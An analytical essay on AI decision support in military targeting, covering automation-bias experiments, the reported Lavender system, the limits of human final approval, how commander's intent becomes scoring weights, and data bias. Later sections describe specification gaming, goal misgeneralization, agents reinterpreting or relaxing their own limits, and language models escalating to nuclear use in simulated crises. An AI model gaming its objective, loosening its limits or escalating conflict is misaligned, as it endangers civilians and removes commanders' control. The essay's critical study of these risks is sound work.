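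Both groups apparently rejected right advice much more often, in 44.4 percent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures are probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials doesn't fit that description. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm, so there should have been about 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 easy rounds with algorithmic advice. Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, it should have contradicted the cadet in about half of them, or 262. The published total is 516, so the count seems to include rounds in which the algorithm and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The finding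 on wrong advice is safer, since participants can't switch to an answer they have already given.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). In the experiment, these descriptions had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and trusting better-tested software more would often be sensible in real life. But a supplier's assurance about testing could influence officers in the same way, whether or not it was justified.

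It is unclear how far the result applies to a headquarters. The cadets were students identifying one aircraft at a time, and the design couldn't measure errors of omission, which matter most for a ranked list. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer whose software has been right for three weeks may therefore be less careful than the cadets were.

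The largest experimental study of military personnel suggests that they trust algorithms too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel in its two experiments showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. This is good evidence that soldiers do not simply accept whatever a system recommends, but weaker evidence about soldiers who have used a system for months under superiors who expect a certain number of targets a day.

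In October 2023 Lushenko, of the U.S. Army War College, surveyed more senior people, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, about AI for strategic decisions. He varied the features of the systems he described and found that the officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In *Trust but verify* (2024) he also reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. These officers don't seem gullible, but such surveys record attitudes, and people who are sceptical of AI in general may still accept a particular recommendation when they are busy.

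Rejecting good advice from software can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgment instead. Training people simply to distrust software would therefore be a poor remedy for automation bias.

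### Lavender

The best-known allegation of effective delegation in war concerns the Israeli system Lavender. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. According to its sources, developers trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then searched for people with similar characteristics and gave almost everyone in Gaza a risk score from 1 to 100. One source who had worked with the data scientists objected that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. Lavender could therefore have learned to associate patterns in rescue workers' phone records with militants.

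The number of people the system marked depended on the army's cutoff, which changed repeatedly. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research site at Utrecht University, puts the peak at 37,000. Abraham reports that the army approved the lists for sweeping use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent had the suspected affiliation. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

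Officers didn't have to examine the intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One source told Abraham that he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Because the armed groups' fighters are men, this check could catch a woman selected by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker with a high score. If the account is accurate, a different score would have changed who lived, and the reviewing officer had almost no chance of noticing a wrong one.

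Abraham's sources described a similar problem with estimates of civilian casualties. To save time, they said, the army often didn't check how many people were in a house. Instead, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that the army thought had left. If the army thought half the neighbourhood had left, a house that had ten residents before the war would be counted as having five, even if relatives had moved in.

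The Israeli military disputes much of this. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarises the military's position as saying that the computer's output is advisory and people make the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted.

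The military's rules and the sources' accounts could both be accurate, because a headquarters can require independent checks and still not carry them out. Outsiders can't settle the matter from anonymous testimony and general denials. If senior commanders knew the error rate and chose the confidence cutoff, they made a deliberate decision close to formal delegation, which matters for deciding who is to blame. But the officer reviewing a particular name would still have had no better way to tell if it was one of the mistakes.

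### Does a final approval preserve judgment?

Armed forces often answer concerns about such systems by pointing to the person who approves the strike. The argument has several premises, most of which usually go unstated:

1. The software only makes recommendations, and nobody uses force until a person approves.
2. That person is free to refuse or to choose something else.
3. That person has the information, time and skill to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.
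4. That person actually uses them.
5. Therefore the judgment behind the strike is that person's own.

Defenders of military AI mostly assert that a person approves each strike. Admiral Cooper of U.S. Central Command promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" in a statement reproduced in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. In Task & Purpose, the retired Air Force general David Deptula says "the critical distinction" is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. Human approval rules out formal delegation, but a commander can still delegate judgment in practice, because the commander who chose to strike a tank from a list that left out trucks also made the final decision.

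Critics mainly dispute the premise that the person approving a recommendation can recognise a bad one. They made their case to Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The critics warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions involving AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

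The organisations had already put related objections in writing. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for limits on speed and scale to keep systems "within the cognitive capacities of users", and for a guarantee that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". A joint statement published by Amnesty International USA accuses Israel of using such systems in a way that dilutes human responsibility. The call for limits on speed and scale is the most useful of these to a commander, because a headquarters can measure how many recommendations each person handles and how long they spend on each. More time wouldn't be enough on its own, though, because someone who spends an hour checking ten correctly labelled tanks still won't see three trucks that aren't on the screen.

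Critics also doubt that approvers use the means they have to notice errors. Just Security warns that automation bias can lead operators to defer to a system despite contradictory evidence, particularly under pressure. The experiments only partly support this. Cadets occasionally followed wrong advice that they could have checked, and the Israeli participants were more inclined to reject the system's advice. The case against relying on final approval is therefore stronger where people lack the means to notice an error than where they have the means but trust the system too much.

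Defenders can rightly reply, without relying on the signature, that commanders have always worked from lists and estimates prepared by other people, many of which would fail the same test. A brigade commander can't personally count the residents of a house, whether the estimate comes from a program or a tired captain. Commanders were therefore delegating judgment in practice long before AI. But they can check a captain by asking what he or she left out and why, having the captain brief the plan back, and learning over several months which kinds of mistake that captain makes. Someone who relies on software in the same way needs equivalent checks.

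Another defence, published in Small Wars Journal (2026), concedes more. Some threats, such as incoming missiles, move too fast for a person to approve each response. The essay's question is therefore which missions need real-time approval and which a force can lawfully carry out through autonomy "bounded in advance by human command". On this view, commanders exercise their judgment when they set the limits, and final approval matters less. This account of fast operations is more candid, but it means that a mistake in the limits affects every later action, as the broad criteria in the Patriot's computer did.

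Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which three House members introduced in July, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. A scout who can see the house beside the crossing might correct the estimate of two residents. But the rule applies to targets the software has proposed, so a commander at the river could comply by having a scout confirm that the first vehicle on the list is a tank.

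## How a commander's intent is turned into code

A captain who receives an order works out what it means in the current situation. Software that ranks targets or tasks needs that meaning expressed as numbers. The people who choose the numbers have usually never met the commander and may have chosen them years before the operation began.

Suppose a brigade has to keep a bridge standing until a town's residents have crossed it. The brigade's software scores the tasks its drones and guns could carry out and lists them from highest score to lowest.

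### From the order to the score

The commander's intent is that the townspeople get across and that the bridge is still standing when they have. A scoring program can't use that sentence, so its designers need a measurable objective. Nobody can measure whether an evacuation will succeed while it is still going on, so they use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the real goal. This program has three, each running from 0 to 1. Confidence is how sure the software is of its findings, relevance is how much the task matters to the mission, and quickness is how soon the brigade could finish it. All three are sensible, since no staff wants to chase false alarms or get its results too late.

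The designers then choose features and labels. Features are the facts the model receives about each task, such as the type of object and its distance from friendly troops. Labels are the answers people attach to training examples, in this case how relevant each past task was. An omission at this step is hard to fix later. If no feature records whether the force wants to use a crossing or deny it to the enemy, the model can't account for the difference, however many examples it gets.

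During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the labels. A large model has billions of these weights, which nobody sets by hand. The scoring weights are a separate handful of numbers that a person types in to set how much confidence, relevance and quickness each count toward a task's score. A task appears on the screen only if its score reaches a threshold.

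Staff officers make the last choices in the field, where they select a map area, filter by type of object and, if the system includes a language model, type a request. The model usually also receives standing instructions from the company that supplies the software.

Little public information exists about who makes these choices in systems now in use, and it can be unclear whether a system uses a language model at all. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists American contracts for decision support that uses language models, but it marks that use as "inferred" for one of them, Palantir's extension of the Army's Vantage platform. The division of labour below is therefore only what is likely when a military programme office buys software from a vendor.

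| Step | In the bridge example | Who probably chooses | What the commander normally sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Keep the bridge standing until the townspeople have crossed | Commander | All of it |
| Measurable objective | Score tasks by confidence, relevance and quickness | Programme office writes the requirement, vendor picks the measures | A name such as "priority score" |
| Features and labels | Past tasks, with labels for relevance | Vendor, perhaps with advice from officers | Nothing |
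| Training | The model's relevance scores come to match the labels | Vendor | Perhaps an accuracy figure |
| Scoring weights and thresholds | 0.5 for confidence, 0.2 for relevance, 0.3 for quickness | Vendor sets defaults, programme office accepts them, staff may be able to change them | The ranked list |
| Prompts and settings | Map area, filters, typed requests | Staff, on top of the vendor's instructions | Whatever the staff reports |

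The commander writes the top row and sees the final list. If the list looks wrong, the cause could be in any of the rows between, and the staff can probably change only the last two.

### Why new weights don't save the bridge

The software must rank three tasks. Task A is to watch some distant parked trucks. Task B is to investigate a possible demolition team at the bridge. Task C is to destroy the bridge, which is on the list because the brigade has the means to do it. The model rates C as highly relevant because it learned from earlier campaigns in which commanders wanted to deny crossings to the enemy. C also scores high on confidence and quickness, because a bridge is easy to recognise and doesn't move.

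| Task | Confidence | Relevance | Quickness | Score, inherited weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | Score, revised weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: watch distant parked trucks | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.785 | 0.49 |
| B: investigate possible demolition team | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| C: destroy the bridge | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.958 |

Each score is a weighted sum. With the inherited weights, A's score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.785. Under these weights, the task that would wreck the operation ranks first and the task the commander most needs ranks last.

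A staff officer who notices this might triple the weight on relevance, from 0.2 to 0.6. That moves B above A, but C stays on top. No choice of weights would put B first, because C scores higher on every measure, by 0.39 on confidence, 0.05 on relevance and 0.55 on quickness.

The staff therefore needs another remedy in addition to new weights. It could add a hard constraint, a rule that removes an option whatever its score, or have the vendor correct the relevance labels and retrain the model. Either remedy puts B first, but only with the revised weights. Under the inherited weights, if a constraint removes C, the parked trucks come first. If new labels cut C's relevance to zero, the trucks also come first, and C still scores 0.78, just behind them and well ahead of the demolition team.

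A constraint is quicker, if the software lets staff add one, but it has to cover the right actions. A rule against the task "destroy the bridge" wouldn't stop the software from proposing a heavy bomb against a demolition team standing on it. A rule against any strike likely to damage the bridge would prevent this, but only if the damage estimate is right. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) warn that rigorous rules can block creative solutions, but they accept this because misaligned behaviour could be catastrophic.

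New labels take longer but could also correct the ranking of other bridges. They need a new feature that records what the commander wants the crossing for. Without it, the retrained model would rank bridges incorrectly the next time a commander wants a bridge destroyed.

An officer would notice "destroy the bridge" at the top of the list. The same learned preference would be harder to spot in a recommendation to move the guards elsewhere, which makes sense if nobody needs the bridge. The ranking of A over B is also easy to miss, because watching trucks is a normal task for a drone.

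### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

AI researchers have terms for both faults. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal objective but not the intent behind it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) credits this definition to Krakovna and colleagues. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization as a system meeting the intended objective under training conditions but pursuing a different one in use.

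If a fixed formula ranks the parked trucks above the demolition team, the fault is a poor formula. Specification gaming begins when the software can search for tasks that raise its score, or when developers train it to do so. It would then fill the list with parked vehicles, which are easy to identify and quick to observe, and the average score would go up while nobody watched the bridge. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a similar military example, in which a system learns to prefer low-value targets that are easy to confirm over high-value ones.

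The high score for destroying the bridge is an example of goal misgeneralization. In the earlier campaigns, "serve the commander's purpose" and "bring down crossings" led to the same answers, so the training examples fit both goals. The labels were correct at the time, and the goals called for different answers only when a commander needed a bridge to stay up. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a comparable case, in which a system earns rewards for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine" and then meets an enemy who fights in irregular ways. The boundary between the two faults isn't always sharp, since one could also say that the vendor specified relevance too narrowly from the start.

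One way to tell the two errors apart is to ask whether the recommendation would have been right under the training conditions. Destroying the bridge would have been right, so the relevance model would have scored very well on a careful test under those conditions. Preferring easy tasks to important ones would have been a mistake in the old campaigns too, so the same test could have caught it.

The Pentagon's technology readiness levels run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in an operational environment. The relevance model could have earned a 9 in the earlier campaigns and still have been wrong for this one. Browne and Bailey criticise the scale and would therefore assess separately whether a system's behaviour matches its human commanders' goals, although they admit that how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming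 in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers study gaming directly in the settings where people use the models.

### Orders in plain language

Before language models, a commander couldn't give this kind of software a new goal in the middle of an operation. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, explains that developers had to anticipate each condition, such as an object crossing a perimeter, and code it or train for it. With a language model, a commander can say that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask which one. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

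This would probably solve the crudest problem at the bridge. A capable language model given the order "keep the bridge standing until everyone is across" is unlikely to propose destroying it, and may well infer that a demolition team matters more than parked trucks.

But the interpretation is harder to inspect. The weight of 0.2 on relevance was a bad choice, yet anyone with access could read and change it. With a language model, there may be no written record of how much weight the bridge gets against speed or the safety of the drones. Davidovic describes how agents, which are language models with tools and memory, break a goal into sub-goals and reorder them as the situation changes. An agent might start with patrols at the bridge and drop them when an unknown aircraft appears. Because it also uses stored information, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an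 officer. The officer then can't easily tell whether the agent had additional information or made a mistake.

Davidovic adds that when a language model runs the process, it also interprets the rules about when to consult a person. It likewise interprets a prompt instruction such as "never damage the bridge", so the instruction may work nearly every time but isn't a hard constraint. To enforce one, the headquarters needs ordinary code outside the model that checks each proposal and blocks the forbidden ones.

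*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) tested four small models on ten mission commands. Some models produced commands that did what the user had asked but violated the operation's policy constraints. Gemma-2B made no errors, while another model failed every command about unknown vehicles. Ten commands are too few to estimate how often models violate policy this way, and today's leading models are far more capable than these four.

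*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test that included some of those leading models. It gave twenty models the orders and staff documents for ten invented crises and asked for a mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs. Across the models, the briefs met 58 percent of the requirements whose answer a document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that a planner would have to infer. In one scenario, a force had to protect Cuban civilians while it prepared plans for regime change, which still needed approval. A good brief would point out that the force must keep the two tasks separate, the kind of requirement a commander might leave unsaid.

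About six in ten failures were omissions, so a commander reading the brief would often find no wrong sentence in it. The test included no briefs written by human staffs, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

The vendor's content filter also affected the results. It cut off nine of the briefs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the crises, without a message that the model had refused. A staff in a hurry could mistake such a brief for a short but complete one.

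A model can make its interpretation of an order visible by writing it in a fixed format before anything acts on it. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) does this for civilian robots. A language model turns a spoken-style instruction into a policy with destinations, keep-out zones, time limits and numeric costs for crossing certain areas. The benchmark of 150 commands counts a policy as correct only if it matches the reference and adds nothing that the robot could execute. The bridge order might become a no-strike zone around the structure that lasts until the evacuation ends. An officer could read that and object to it. But the format has no obvious place for the reason behind the zone, so the policy would give little guidance once the situation changed.

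### From an order to a ranked plan

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design that covers the whole planning process. Two of them work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. A language model extracts the purpose, stated tasks and implied tasks from the written order sent by higher headquarters. Other models combine maps, weather and sensor reports into a picture of the enemy. The system then generates courses of action and tests each one against the enemy's most likely plan in a simulated wargame. It compares the results by probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommends a course of action to the commander, who decides.

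Because the steps are separate, each produces something the staff can check. An officer could read the extracted purpose and correct it before the wargame starts. Park and colleagues deliberately avoid a single model that goes straight from data to plan, and want the system to show where in the operation each option gains or loses its advantage. They say mission analysis needs the highest precision of any step, because mistakes there lead to flawed plans. The implied tasks are the most worrying part of that step, because models did poorly in MA-Bench on what they had to infer.

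The commander's purpose could also get lost later, in the scoring. The purpose that the language model extracts affects the ranking only through the wargame's definition of success. Suppose the wargame counts a run as successful if no enemy unit crosses the river. Destroying the bridge would then succeed almost every time, with very little damage to the brigade. Park and colleagues don't specify who defines success or how to weigh it against losses. They would train the wargame partly on doctrine and historical combat data, which could carry the old preference for destroying crossings into the new system.

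So far this is a design. Park and colleagues report no trials and leave validation by simulation to future work.

### Building intent into the software beforehand

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the National Defense University in Washington, propose that commanders' choices shape the software before an operation begins. They call the idea SYNTHComm and set it out in *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense. They agree with critics that approving only the final strike comes too late, but approving every intermediate step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would therefore translate a commander's intent into constraints and weighting functions that apply to every automated decision.

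Annett and Giordano describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), much as a sound engineer separates low notes from high ones. Low frequencies stand for what changes slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly each part comes through, and applying it to A(f) gives the system's actual behaviour, S(f). In an ordinary filter, S(f) = W(f) × A(f), so a weight of 0.2 would reduce a reaction to a fifth of its strength. Annett and Giordano also want to use fuzzy logic, which allows values between true and false, so that people and machines can share control by degrees.

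It's hard to see how an engineer would build this, because the diagram's caption describes S(f) as supervisory constraints while the text describes it as behaviour. A deeper problem is that frequency measures how fast something changes, not whether it serves the mission. The learned preference for destroying bridges is extremely stable, so a filter that preserves slow components could preserve it along with the commander's intent. The demolition team, by contrast, is a sudden local event. Someone would still have to identify the bad preference and remove it, as in the three-task example.

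Later versions of the proposal deal more with people and procedures. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts*, assign roles to commanders, staffs and AI at each stage of the U.S. Army's planning process. *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), which Giordano and Annett wrote for an Army blog, applies the idea to mission command. INSS, a research institute at the same university, restates the model in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, which calls for real-time diagnostics and decision paths that people can follow. Such decision paths could matter more than the spectrum, because a commander who can follow the path to a recommendation has some chance of finding the inherited label.

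The basic idea is still reasonable. The software will reflect somebody's priorities, and it is better for a commander to set them deliberately than to inherit a vendor's defaults. The bridge example supports this to a limited extent, since revised weights and one constraint gave the right ranking.

### The case nobody foresaw

A serious objection to all such schemes is that commander's intent is meant for situations nobody foresaw, but designers can only encode what they have thought of. Encoded intent is therefore another plan, and it will fail in the same situations as other plans.

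Suppose enemy tanks break through and will reach the bridge in an hour, while a third of the townspeople are still waiting to cross. The commander may want to destroy the bridge to protect those already on the far side, or to hold it no matter what. The rule against damaging the bridge was a good translation of the intent on the first day, but its purpose was to save the townspeople, and it can't help the commander choose between these options.

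Some officers and researchers argue that newer machines can interpret intent on the spot, as a subordinate does. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) bases this claim partly on his own experience. Since 2023 he has commanded a growing set of AI agents at home that search for underpriced computer hardware, and he says they keep working within his intent when he is out of reach. He wants commanders to qualify agents for each task separately because their abilities are uneven. In the test results he cites, one model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a task that takes a person ten seconds.

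His experience shows that agents can act on a general instruction for a long time, but if an agent in his basement misunderstands him, he would lose a graphics card at most. The uneven results also weaken his case, because success on a hard task evidently doesn't guarantee success on an easy one. A commander can qualify an agent only on tasks that someone has thought of, and its results on those tasks are weak evidence of what it will do in other situations.

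Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the reply with a fictional story about an unmanned vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander has told it to put concealment before speed and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the best detour adds 7 percent, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the message arrives. The vehicle did what a good subordinate would have done, but Hepworth and colleagues chose both the ending and a limit that was safe to exceed. If software at the bridge had the same freedom to relax its limits when it lost radio contact, it might relax the one that protects the bridge.

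Davidovic doubts that human judgment during development and testing can settle the matter beforehand. If an agent keeps reinterpreting its goal, she argues, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's may explain what it did. This objection is stronger against agents than against the scoring program, because anyone with the weights and labels could trace that program's mistake at the bridge. She concludes that militaries can't justifiably use such agents to fuse data and manage battles in lethal operations. Her conclusion seems too sweeping for an agent that only drafts options within limits enforced by separate code, but the worry is fair for one that can also change its own limits.

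A more modest approach is to encode only what the commander already knows and have the software call a person when something unexpected happens. But unexpected events are hard to detect. Low confidence is an obvious trigger, yet at the bridge the worst option had a confidence of 0.99. Human subordinates don't set an especially high standard, as Shattuck and Woods found when they gave company commanders unexpected reports.

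Commanders could reduce the problem by saying, when they give the order, which limits the software may relax by itself and which only a named person may lift. The software should be allowed to relax the 5 percent limit on the detour, but only a named person should be able to lift the ban on damaging the bridge. The software should also keep showing the options that the ban rules out, marked as excluded by an order. Otherwise, when the tanks break through, the staff may not see that destroying the bridge is still an option.

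## Outdated records, skewed training data and hidden preferences

A rule such as "never damage the bridge" only helps if the software has accurate information and the staff knows which options it tends to favor. People often use "bias" for any distortion in such software, so the word covers at least four separate faults, and fixing one does not fix the others.

Suppose a brigade's software puts a warehouse full of grain near the top of its target list. Any of the four could be the cause:

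| Fault | How it could put the warehouse on the list | What would correct it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale record | The database still lists an ammunition depot, though a grain merchant bought the building three years ago | Update the record |
| Skewed training examples | Almost every large warehouse in the training images was military | Add images of civilian warehouses from the area and retrain |
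| Labels that encode habits | Past analysts marked every guarded warehouse as military, and the model learned to do the same | Relabel the examples using evidence of what the buildings held |
| Preferences from general training | The language model that drafts the plan tends to recommend a strike when the evidence is mixed | Change its instructions or replace it, then test again |

Retraining wouldn't help with the stale record, because a better model would read the same wrong entry.

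### Stale records

Old entries can do a lot of damage even when the model works perfectly. Suppose a target database lists 1,000 buildings, and each year 2 percent of those still used as recorded change to another use. If nobody updates the database for ten years, about 183 entries will be wrong (1,000 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰)). Software that correctly matches every building to its entry will still be wrong about how those 183 are used. Its confidence score won't drop either, because the score usually measures the quality of the match, not the age of the entry.

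The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an ageing American target database, citing Los Angeles Times reporting on the strike on a school in Minab. The database's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Faster targeting makes the problem worse, because a staff that draws ten times as many targets from the same database also draws about ten times as many wrong entries.

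Staff can spot a stale record by the date someone last looked at the building to confirm its use, rather than the date someone last edited the file. A record may also be stale if it disagrees with an independent source. Some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. This would be cheap and could reveal that a building is now a shop or a clinic, but it would miss any change that the public map has also missed.

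### Training examples from the wrong place or season

If most of a recognition model's training images show tanks in desert sun, filmed from the side, the model learns little that helps it recognize a tank with a snow-covered turret or one seen from directly above in a satellite image. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes earlier recognition software as brittle because it was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. That brittleness strengthened a belief among imagery analysts that only people could interpret complex scenes.

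Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy. In later Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. The 80 and 60 percent figures probably come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that Maven got worse. It is also unclear how much worse human analysts did in bad weather, which would be the fair comparison for the figure below 30 percent.

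In a 2021 U.S. Air Force test, an experimental target-recognition program did well under perfect conditions, Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. When the sensor angle changed subtly, the program was right only about 25 percent of the time but rated its confidence at 90 percent. A model learns to recognize targets and to assign confidence from the same examples, so its confidence is a poor warning of errors on views that those examples don't cover.

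The sign of this fault is that the model's checked accuracy falls below its stated confidence in a new place or season. Even a small check can reveal a large gap. If a model claims 90 percent confidence, an analyst who checks 20 of its detections should find about 18 correct. If the model is right only a quarter of the time, the analyst would find about five. Twenty detections are too few to reliably detect smaller gaps, because a model that is right 90 percent of the time would still get 16 or fewer correct about one time in eight. Checking detections also doesn't reveal the vehicles the model missed, so someone has to watch some of the raw footage.

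Recent figures for accuracy are scarce. After the Minab strike of February 2026, Military Times still relied on the 2024 data. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sorted 40 percent more imagery in a year with help from computer vision, but this measures volume, not accuracy. The models have probably improved since 2024, though by how much is hard to tell from public sources.

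A single new percentage wouldn't help a commander much anyway. Suppose drones film 1,000 vehicles, ten of which carry bridging equipment. The model flags nine of the ten, but also flags 2 percent of the other 990, or about 20 vehicles. It classifies about 98 percent of the vehicles correctly, yet about 20 of the 29 it flags carry no bridging equipment. Commanders need to know how many real targets the model misses and how many of the vehicles it flags are false alarms, separately for each kind of terrain and weather.

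Gaps in coverage also matter for facial recognition. Wood and colleagues discuss Clearview AI, which offered facial recognition to Ukraine and claims to have collected 10 billion images of faces, including 2 billion from Russian social media. The system's overall reliability is unclear. If a person isn't in the collection, any match the system returns for them must be wrong.

### Labels that preserve old habits

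A label records what an analyst concluded, and the analyst may have been wrong. Developers often test a model against labels from the same analysts who labelled its training data. If those analysts consistently made the same mistake, a model scores higher by copying it. The Israeli military's Lavender system may be an example, since a source told the journalist Yuval Abraham that its training data on militants included civil defence workers.

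Such habits are most dangerous when they turn age, sex, dress or home district into a proxy for threat. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, 4,000 of them adult men, and 200 of those men are fighters. Knowing that someone is an adult man raises the chance that he is a fighter from 2 percent to 5 percent. The correlation is real, but 95 percent of the men are civilians. Now suppose hurried analysts labelled as fighters half the groups of men they saw near the river at night, and almost none of the groups that included women. A model trained on their labels would give a high threat score to men who fish there at night.

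Deleting the entry for sex from the data wouldn't fix this, because height, clothing, phone use and hours of movement carry some of the same information, and a model can learn the pattern from them. Home district can mislead in a similar way. If analysts searched one district more thoroughly than the others, it will have more known fighters per head even if the true rates are equal, and living there will raise a person's score.

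Checking a sample by hand may not reveal the problem, because the people checking may share the habit. Better evidence comes from cases where someone later learned the truth, such as through captured documents or a visit to the site. If the false alarms fall mainly on young men or on one district, the labels are a likely cause. A staff can also change one detail in a record, such as a man's age from 70 to 25, and see how much the score changes. Some change may be justified, since few fighters are 70. But if the change in age alone raises the score above the threshold for a strike, the model is treating an ordinary fact about civilians as evidence against them.

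### Preferences that a language model brings with it

Developers train general-purpose language models on huge collections of text and then adjust them with human feedback, usually long before an armed force uses them. This training can give a model leanings that no officer chose. Researchers have mostly studied one of these, the tendency to escalate conflicts.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model played all eight invented nations for 14 days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict.

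No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear action in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time.

Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may learn this tendency from the academic literature, which covers how nations escalate more than how they de-escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that nuclear states publicly exaggerate their willingness to use their weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. Both explanations are plausible but untested. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base presumably learned from much the same text, so the gap between them suggests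 that later training also matters a great deal.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude reached tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Eight of the available actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

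Accounts of this study differ on what happened in 95 percent of the games. Panda and Reddie write that it was tactical nuclear use, whereas Payne, like King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), reports nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats. Both may be right, because Payne's percentages imply that 32 of the 42 sides reached tactical use, and those sides could be spread over 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent.

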